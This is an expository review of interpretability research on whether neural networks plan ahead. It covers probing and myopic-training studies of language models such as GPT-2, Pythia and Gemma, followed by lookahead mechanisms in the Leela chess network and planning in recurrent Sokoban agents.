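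Pochinkov and colleagues say that planning exists at a given scale if information about text at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a probe might detect a plan that isn't there, and they leave open how much the decoded information affects what the model writes. Their prompts named, in vague terms, the topics each text should cover, so the hidden states at the blank line may reflect a topic that attention retrieved from the prompt.

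The timing of the signal fits either explanation. In Gemma-2-9B, text decoded from the tokens just before the break had an average similarity of only 0.12 to the next topic, rising to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The researchers call this behaviour myopic, since the model seems to turn to the next topic only when it reaches the break. Outlines of the whole response, decoded from the end of the prompt, were also weak, with only 24% sharing even minimal detail with the real outline.

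### How much the preceding text gives away

Engineers already use the information that language models hold about later tokens. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that ordinary models hold a large amount of it, and adds training with placeholder tokens so that a model can produce several tokens at once. Because of that extra training, the model's ability to do this doesn't show how much information an unmodified model holds about later tokens, or how many tokens ahead it extends.

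Ma and Rui measured how far ahead tokens could be read in unmodified models. In their control on ordinary text from the Pile, which *Future Lens* also used, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than predictions from word frequencies. This held at every layer of all three models they tested.

With about 21,000 test predictions at each distance, chance is unlikely to have hidden a sizeable effect. A probe trained on more data might still have found one, since 1,000 training passages contain few examples of any rare word. The result is consistent with *Future Lens*, where the linear maps' accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at four tokens.

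A stricter control compares the hidden state with the text that produced it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for stories. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, and another model identified 23,355 events in them. Each event had one or more labels for whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear probes used the hidden state at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events, and did better than guessing from the labels' overall frequencies for at least four events ahead.

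Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on numerical summaries of the story so far, made by a separate model with no access to the hidden states. Predictions from the hidden states were clearly better only for the next event, where average precision, a score from 0 to 1, was 0.04 to 0.09 higher. A hidden plan is therefore not needed to explain the longer-range predictions. The researchers also steered two of the models along the direction their probe had found for changes in relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering made these changes more frequent or less frequent, as intended, but made the writing somewhat worse. Steering had no comparable effect in Gemma-4-31B, even though that model's hidden states had given the most accurate predictions.

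## Whether GPT-2 and Pythia prepare for later tokens

The *Future Lens* experiments didn't show whether GPT-J computes something at "in" purely to help it write "York" later (pre-caching) or only reuses what it needed to predict "New" (breadcrumbs). Probes and transplants can't distinguish the two, because the hidden state contains the information in both cases. Wu and colleagues instead removed the part of training that rewards preparation and measured how much worse their models became.

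### How a later error changes an earlier computation

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but it helps to imagine a separate copy θᵢ for each position *i*. If ℓⱼ is again the error at position *j*, the gradient ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ describes how that error changes when copy *i* changes. Attention only reaches backwards, so the computation at *i* can't affect errors before *i*. The gradient of the total error is therefore

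∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

For a text with three predictions, this sum has six terms. The three with *i* = *j* improve each position's own prediction. The other three change the computation at position 1 to help positions 2 and 3, and the computation at position 2 to help position 3. These cross-position terms can train a model to pre-cache. They can also conflict with the other three terms, since a hidden state has limited capacity. In the LessWrong discussion of *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, one commenter describes this as a capacity budget, in which a model may trade slightly lower accuracy on one token for a larger gain on a later one.

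Myopic training drops the cross-position terms. Later positions still attend to earlier hidden states and learn to read them, but training treats those states as fixed numbers, so an error on "York" can no longer change what the network computes at "in". Wu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions that real transformers don't meet, this procedure produces a model in which each position makes its own prediction as well as it can, given the past. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be close to zero.

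### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed an artificial task that is very hard without it. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch that is on with probability *p*. When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat *x*ₙ. When it is on, the answer depends on the previous ten numbers:

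*y*ₙ = sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)

The model has two layers, each of which reads from other positions and then computes. A model that prepares can compute sin(10*x*ₙ) in its first layer at position *n*, even though the result is useless there. If the switch comes on a few positions later, the second layer only has to collect ten sines and add them. A model that doesn't prepare has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in one step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

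The table gives each kind of model's error, scaled by *p*. A model that always answers zero has a scaled error of 1.26. The second column follows from the task's design, since a given sine is wasted if the switch stays off for ten positions in a row.

| Probability that the switch is on | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
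| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

At *p* = 0.1, myopic training leaves an error about 60 times larger. The first row is perhaps more surprising, because the ordinary model learned to compute the sines even though nine in ten were never used. Linear probes confirmed that it computed them in advance. After the first layer, the hidden state at each position contained the sine of that position's own number but not those of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, since *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship.

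Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. They then limited the numbers to five digits and padded them with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict, so the network can use those positions for other work. The ordinary model improved with longer padding, but the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit problems fell from 39% to 5%, probably because the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find and its training did not reward using the extra positions.

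### A small gap in GPT-2

Preparing for later tokens helps far more on these tasks than on ordinary text. To test a language model, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, where lower values are better.

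The ordinary model scored 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, a myopia gap of 0.12. Compared with myopic training, ordinary training raised the probability of the correct token by about 13% on a geometric average. A model that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training had never rewarded any position for helping a later one. The myopic model was better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

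The gap could also be small if an ordinary model prepared a lot but gave up almost as much accuracy on the next token as it gained on later ones. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another model that took its past hidden states from the finished ordinary model and had only to predict the next token. It scored 3.26, so the ordinary GPT-2 was giving up only about 0.02 at each position to help with later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do.

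That conclusion is about average text, and rhyming end words are a tiny fraction of it, so a network could prepare every rhyme it writes and the average loss would hardly change. The 64-token passages are long enough for a couplet but too short to show any benefit from preparing further ahead.

### What "increases with scale" rests on

Wu and colleagues also report that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. They tested eight open Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap in loss grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. They show the losses only in a graph, so the trend is clearer than the size of the gap for any one model.

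Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models from scratch, but doing the same with the larger Pythia models would have required far more data. They instead started from finished Pythia models and trained each one further on 10 million passages, with either ordinary or myopic training. Every model had therefore already been through ordinary training. A large model may have come to depend on pre-cached information and then had too little further training to learn a substitute. In that case, the gap measures how much a model loses when training stops reinforcing pre-caching, and a model trained myopically from the start might do better.

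The training settings also changed with model size. The smallest model was trained on batches of 512 passages and the largest on batches of 64, so the largest received about eight times as many updates, at a fifth of the learning rate. The ordinary and myopic versions had the same settings at each size, so comparisons between them are fair. But the trend across sizes combines the effects of scale and training settings.

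Even in Pythia, preparing for later tokens influenced training less than predicting the next token did. In saved checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model, the gradient from each position's own prediction was always larger than the gradient from predictions at later positions.

Size isn't the only factor, since even a small model can evidently depend heavily on pre-caching. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn trained four-layer models on simple children's stories, again in passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic training only 3.29. That gap of 0.76 is six times the gap in GPT-2, a much larger network, though the two experiments used different texts and amounts of training, so the losses aren't directly comparable. Pre-caching wasn't necessary for grammar, since probes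 for parts of speech worked about equally well on the ordinary and myopic models, but it did contribute to a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested the conflict between present and later predictions by changing the architecture. They added an extra step after every token, so that one hidden state could serve later positions while another made the prediction. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, and the design lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. The larger gain at 1.7 billion might suggest that preparation matters more in larger models.

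Their controls point to a different explanation. One control model had the same extra step and the same amount of long-term memory, but used a single hidden state for both jobs. The separated design beat it by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size, with no upward trend, so nearly all the growth in the gain came from the extra computation. The separated design's advantage over another control, which stored twice as much, was 0.008 at the smallest size and 0.019 to 0.025 at the other four. Separating the two jobs seems to help, which supports the idea that they compete, but these results give little reason to think the competition grows with size.

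On their own, the myopia results show only that larger Pythia models lose more performance when further training no longer rewards preparing for later tokens. In a different kind of experiment, Hanna and Ameisen found that planning on simple tasks improved with size in Qwen3 models, which strengthens the case that preparation increases with model size.

### Which features in Gemma 2 help later tokens

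A myopia gap describes a whole model and doesn't identify what the model prepares. Rofin and colleagues examined single features instead, and they point out that apparently useless features can arise without pre-caching or breadcrumbs. Because every position uses the same weights, a feature that one position needs can also appear at positions that don't need it. They call this circuit sharing, and myopic training does not prevent it.

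Rofin and colleagues found that a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello represented even those squares whose colour made no difference to the next legal move, though less accurately than the others. They tracked the gradients throughout training and attributed these representations partly to pre-caching and apparently more to circuit sharing. A language model could likewise activate rhyme features at a newline partly because the same weights produce those features at the end of a line, where they are needed. Even if the features arose this way, the model could still use them to plan.

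Tracking every gradient is too expensive for a large model, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, they estimated the role of each feature from the finished network. They took 16,384 features from one middle layer and found texts in which each was strongly active. They then removed the feature at one position *i* and measured how much the model's predictions changed there and over the following tokens. If *d*ⱼ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token *j*, measured as a KL divergence, the score of a feature *w* is

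*Q*(*w*) = (*d*ᵢ₊₂ + *d*ᵢ₊₃ + …) / *d*ᵢ₊₁

A feature's *Q* score is low if it mostly affects the next token and high if it mostly affects later tokens. Rofin and colleagues show that *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct learning in the gradients near the end of training. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, as expected for a feature that matters immediately. The highest score, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in computer code. Features related to code and text structure were unusually common at both extremes.

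Rofin and colleagues then asked whether the high-scoring features make later tokens readable from Gemma's hidden state, as they had been from GPT-J's. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from that state, then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the map relied on most. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are readable, features with a high *Q* should have matched best. Instead, *Q* was negatively correlated with the match at every distance, so the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less than the others. The readable information seems to come mainly from features Gemma was using for its next prediction anyway, which Rofin and colleagues call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

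The correlation is good evidence about what a linear map can extract, but weaker evidence against planning in general. A feature that marks the start of a class definition affects many later tokens without determining any particular one, so it has a high *Q* but is of little use to a map that has to predict a specific token. The score also describes only the finished model, and a feature's role could have changed during training. A correlation across more than 14,000 features can also easily miss a few unusual ones. If Gemma had a planned-word feature like the one for "rabbit" in Claude, it would probably have a high *Q*, since it would barely affect the first word of the line. But "rabbit" came seven words after the newline, too far ahead for these maps to predict, and the maps were trained on general text, in which couplets are rare.

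### How training on correct text can discourage planning

The gradient sum shows that ordinary training can reward preparation, but that reward can disappear. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces the problem to teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving a model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict each new one, so that during training it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

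A simple path-finding task illustrates the problem. Several paths lead outward from a central node, and only one reaches the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the correct path. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must choose among *d* branches. An easy way to choose is to trace the path back from the goal, since only one path leads there.

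With teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier steps of the path when it learns to predict each later one. It can find every node after the first by looking up the previous one in the list, without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, only the first node still requires it to look ahead. By then, the training signal at that node is almost useless, because a partly correct method of tracing the path gives no better answers than a wrong method.

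The results matched this account. GPT-2 models and Mamba, a different type of network, fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right path about 1/*d* of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it missed the goal.

The lookup brings the errors on later nodes to nearly zero without any help from the first position, so the cross-position terms in the gradient sum give that position almost no training signal to prepare for them. When Bachmann and Nagarajan instead trained models to write the path backwards, which requires no lookahead, even small ones learned the task. They also tried replacing the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token, so that the models could not use the lookup. On some of the easier graphs, the models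 then learned the whole path, starting from the end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently, but still counts it as evidence against teacher forcing. However, the lookup may not fully explain why models fail, because changes that help a model break the task into smaller steps can make it learnable even while the lookup remains available.

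Next-token training does not always prevent lookahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way on other path-finding tasks encoded considerable information about later tokens before they began to answer. On sequences generated from a formal grammar, that information faded after the next few tokens. Whether models learn to look ahead seems to depend on whether the task requires it and whether an easier solution is available.

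Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that models could have the same problem with stories as with their graphs. A writer must think of the backstory that will resolve a conflict before describing the conflict. Training text already contains both the conflict and the backstory, so a model can learn to predict the resolution without learning how to set one up. They offer this as a conjecture, since it is hard to test.

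Rhyme gives a model more reason to plan than this argument implies. The poets whose work it trains on usually planned their endings, so a model that can guess the ending will also predict the words leading up to it a little better. Anticipating "rabbit", for example, raises the probability of "like" three words earlier. But the benefit is small, and teacher forcing removes the penalty for failing to plan. A model learning from a finished couplet never has to find a rhyme for "rain" after writing "and hung her coat behind the kitchen", because the poet has already chosen words that lead to a rhyme.

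Hanna and Ameisen make the same point about articles. If a model fails to predict "an" before "owl", the training text supplies "an" anyway. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could put more pressure on it to plan. In such training, the model writes a complete answer and receives a reward for the result, so a poor early word can spoil the ending and lower the reward. This is a hypothesis about why some models might plan more than others. A direct test would have to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on their own outputs.

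## How the chess network Leela uses future moves

A chess network has a more direct reason to look ahead than a language model that learns from finished text. Whether a sacrifice is good depends on what follows, so a network that misses the follow-up chooses the wrong move, and training penalises that error immediately. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open chess engine, represents a move it would make two turns later in difficult tactical positions. They also found that this representation affects its current move.

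### One hidden state for each square

The full Leela engine combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search program that uses the network's output to explore possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It takes in a board and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, so any lookahead had to happen inside the network. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

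The developers trained this version of Leela to reproduce the results of searches guided by an earlier network. It therefore had to learn to pick, in one pass, moves that a search had found by examining many continuations.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It has one position for each square of the board instead of one for each token, so it always has 64 hidden states. Attention works in both directions, because no square comes before or after another. At the top layer, the network scores each move using only the hidden states of its starting and ending squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might similarly store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

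### Choosing puzzles that call for lookahead

Many good chess moves look good without any calculation, so the researchers needed positions where simple rules of thumb fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

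If the small network fails a puzzle, an obvious heuristic is unlikely to solve it. Because Leela solves the puzzle and the opponent's reply is predictable, the researchers know which future move to look for inside the network. But only one puzzle in 40 passed the filters, so the results can't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

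In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third move, although chess players would call it White's second.

### From h4 back to g6

If Leela chooses the knight move because of the coming checkmate, the network should contain information about the rook move, and h4 is the natural place to look for it. The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated several hundred variations of the board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The researchers kept a variation only if it made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network. This pattern suggests that the change matters for a subtle tactical reason.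 In the example, the two boards differ at h6, two squares up the board from h4.

They then patched hidden states from the altered board into Leela's pass over the original one, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the damage by the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. In the early layers of this example, replacing h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the most damage came from replacing h4, where the rook would land two turns later. In the late layers, it came from replacing g6, from which the network computes the knight move's score.

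The same pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, replacing the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

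The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it landed on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may have been too obvious to need much computation, or removing the opponent's best reply may have left the first move looking just as good.

For the rook move to influence the knight move, information has to get from h4 to g6. To find the route, the researchers patched each of the network's 360 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. One head, L12H12 in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. It assigns 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights on each board. In about 30% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that lets information move from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example is from h4 to g6.

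Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a large effect for one of roughly 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight also had a smaller effect, so the information may have taken other routes or mattered less.

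The network also needs a way to determine what a rook on h4 would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. A rook head could carry information between h4 and the squares a rook there would attack, including the black king's. To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the link to that piece's current square intact, so the network could still consider the move itself. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This test used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so it left out short mates like the one on h4.

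Patching shows that the landing square holds something important, but not what it holds. The researchers therefore trained a probe with the same structure as L12H12. Given the first move's landing square *t*₁, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on each square *y*:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of (*h*ᵧᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* *h*ₜ₁)

Here *h*ᵧ and *h*ₜ₁ are the hidden states of the two squares, *U* and *V* are learned matrices, and the softmax turns 64 scores into probabilities. In the example, the probe compares every square with g6 and should give h4 the highest score. On puzzles it hadn't been trained on, the probe identified the correct landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The 92% depends on how the puzzles were selected,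 since a probe could hardly be so accurate if the opponent had several good replies.

### Calculation or a large stock of patterns

Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They don't describe the algorithm that connects these parts, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

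Much of the evidence for lookahead in Leela comes from sacrifices in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. When the reply landed on a different square, most of the effects were weaker, and removing the single attention weight in L12H12 did less damage than removing the other 4,095. The clearest part of the mechanism may therefore be specialised for this one kind of tactic.

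A sceptic could also argue that Leela recognises patterns spanning several moves without calculating. An experienced player may see at a glance that a certain arrangement of knight, rook and king allows mate. Any such pattern has to include h4, because the rook must be able to move there, so replacing the hidden state at h4 would disrupt recognition as much as calculation. The puzzle filter excludes patterns the small network has learned, but Leela has nearly 300 times as many parameters and could have learned many more.

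On either account, Leela uses information about a later move to choose the present one, so the basic finding stands. The disagreement is about how general this ability is. A network that calculates should handle combinations unlike any it saw in training, while one that relies on stored patterns should often fail.

*Chessformer* (2026) reports that a cross-layer transcoder trained on Maia-3, another chess transformer, learned many features for tactical motifs such as forks and pins, and that these features were most active on the squares involved. This evidence fits both accounts, because a fork feature might be one step in a calculation or might make the calculation unnecessary.

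### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines, using the same network and adding about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines to the original set. Cruz reports the filter thresholds for the original puzzles as 5% and 70%, while Jenner and colleagues report them as 10% and 50%.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. The knight sacrifice is in group 112 because its first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. In group 123, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head in group 112 and mattered less in other groups, while no head stood out in groups 122 and 123. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in five-move puzzles that didn't end in checkmate.

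In most groups of five-move puzzles, the fifth move's landing square affected Leela's choice of first move. The effect was strong in group 11223, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the player then moves somewhere else. It was weak in group 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. In shorter puzzles, the third move's square showed the same difference. In some groups, the attention head L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar machinery at different distances. This makes it less likely that Leela has a separate memorised rule for each distance, although some groups, such as 12334, don't fit this pattern.

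The paper claims that Leela considers moves "up to seven moves ahead", but this count includes the present move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth, six turns after the present one. Patching the seventh move's landing square had only a small effect, and a probe located that square only slightly better in Leela than in a random network. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

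To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Leela also had to predict every move of both continuations with at least 70% confidence. The four squares on which the player's pieces would land in the two lines had to differ, so that patching one line would not directly disturb the other. 609 puzzles met these criteria.

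For the two lines, A and B, patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and patching the square of A's third move often made it more likely to play B's. Leela therefore represents both lines, and the later part of each affects the choice between their first moves. Similarly, changing the balance between "rabbit" and "habit" changed the line of verse Claude wrote. However, the chess result doesn't require Leela to compare the two lines, because evaluating them independently would produce the same pattern. Leela's move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes B's first move less likely makes the other moves more likely.

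Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, offer some support for the idea that Leela evaluates candidate moves independently. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, using transcoders for the feedforward layers and a similar sparse substitute for attention. This method covers more of the network than Anthropic's attribution graphs did because it also breaks down attention. For each candidate move, they removed features one at a time to trace which ones affected the move's probability and which affected each other. They found that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel and that information gradually collects on each move's starting and destination squares.

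Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. They add the finding that the relevant information extends beyond the third move and beyond a single line of play.

### When Leela finds the winning move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined Leela's failures. They used a technique called the logit lens to read a choice of move from every layer of the same network. It switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the remaining hidden states to the normal output.

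In a tournament between these layers, playing strength rose slowly in the middle of the network and sharply near the end. The rating was 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. But the later layers didn't always improve the choice of move. Using almost the same puzzle filters as before, the researchers found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. With the original filters, 23,601 puzzles counted as solved.

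A middle layer could pick the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

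These tests show that lookahead information is present, but not that it put the winning move in first place. The researchers therefore tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. When they also cut the corresponding weight in another head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%. Lookahead was evidently necessary for many of these temporary solutions, and probably for more than the cuts revealed, since lookahead information could still travel by other routes.

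Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final mistakes to a learned preference for safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Giving up a piece is usually a mistake in ordinary games, so a general reluctance to do it would be useful in training. The change seems to happen very late, because 63.4% of the puzzles were still solved after the last attention step, when only one feedforward step remained.

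To test the explanation, the researchers steered the network at layer 13 so that it placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a network steered to play more aggressively should solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that Leela had not solved at any layer. The difference suggests that many of the forgotten solutions were already available inside the network, but part of the improvement must have another cause.

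Leela's estimates of its winning chances also give some reason to doubt that it had worked out the whole combination. The network has a second output that estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In the forgotten puzzles, the average estimated chance of winning was 21.6% before the winning move and 75.6% after it. Even in solved puzzles, the estimate rose from 63.0% to 88.6%. If Leela had reliably followed the line to its end, one might expect the first number to be nearly as high as the second. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the estimate reflects the whole distribution of moves Leela might play, including bad ones. The estimate can therefore be low even when the network has partly recognised the winning line.

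The researchers also checked whether Leela had been trained toward the wrong moves. On each forgotten puzzle, they ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the correct answer. Leela probably learned its preference for safe moves from ordinary games and applies it in positions where it does harm.

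Lin and colleagues describe a similar mistake in BT4. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. They trace the mistake to features that overvalue the defensive role of White's pawn on g2. A network can thus represent a winning continuation and still play another move, so finding lookahead inside it is not enough to predict what it will play.

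### What "future" means in Leela and in Claude

The board position doesn't change while Leela computes. L12H12 moves information from the hidden state of one square to that of another within a single pass, which Jenner and colleagues figuratively describe as moving it "backward in time". While the network chooses the knight move, it represents a possible later rook move to h4. That rook move may never happen, since Black could play differently or Leela could choose another first move.

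After the knight move and Black's reply, Leela receives a new board and computes the rook move from scratch, because it keeps no hidden states from the earlier pass. Changing the hidden state at h4 during the first pass could affect the later rook move only by changing the knight move and therefore the board.

Claude, by contrast, can still read at the end of a line what it stored at the newline, so it didn't have to work out "rabbit" again. But a plan in Claude must come before the words that depend on it, whereas in Leela the squares g6 and h4 can read from each other at every layer.

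Leela provides good evidence for only one of the two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for planning. Its representation of a later move helps it choose a current move that leads to it, which is close to backward planning. It shows no forward planning, because it carries only the board position from one move to the next.

Chess also makes lookahead easier to find than poetry does. Researchers know the best sequence of moves in advance and can look for each future move at the square where the piece will land. A couplet can end in many ways, and researchers first have to find where the model plans the ending. Leela's future moves also depend on an opponent's replies, which the puzzles make mostly predictable, while Claude writes every word of the line itself. The networks that play Sokoban fall between these two cases because they choose moves on a board but also carry hidden states from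 one move to the next.

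## How Sokoban networks build a plan from both ends

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved. A box can also block the route another box needs, so a push that looks like progress may cause the player to fail many moves later.

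In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes. The network tried moves and received rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing levels. It had no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game.

The network has three layers, and each holds a hidden state of 32 numbers for every square of the board. At each update, a square's new hidden state depends mainly on that square and its eight neighbours, and the network uses the same weights for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before every move, for nine updates in sequence. It carries the hidden states over to the next move, whereas Leela starts afresh on every board.

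After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5% when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which let it do more computation before the board changed. A planner should benefit from extra computation, but the researchers defined planning by such behaviour and did not look for a plan inside the network.

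### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

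In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and measured how far ahead its plans reach. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Its F1 score, which also penalizes predicted pushes that never happened, was 0.86.

To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, when the vectors concerned the player's own path, and in 56% to 81% when they concerned a box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, so some of the effect may come from disturbing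 the network in any way. The contrast was clearest for box paths in the third layer, where the probe's vectors succeeded 81% of the time and random vectors 4%.

These levels were handmade and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on 24,000 positions from hard levels, and made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value α:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p*/‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *p*·*h*)

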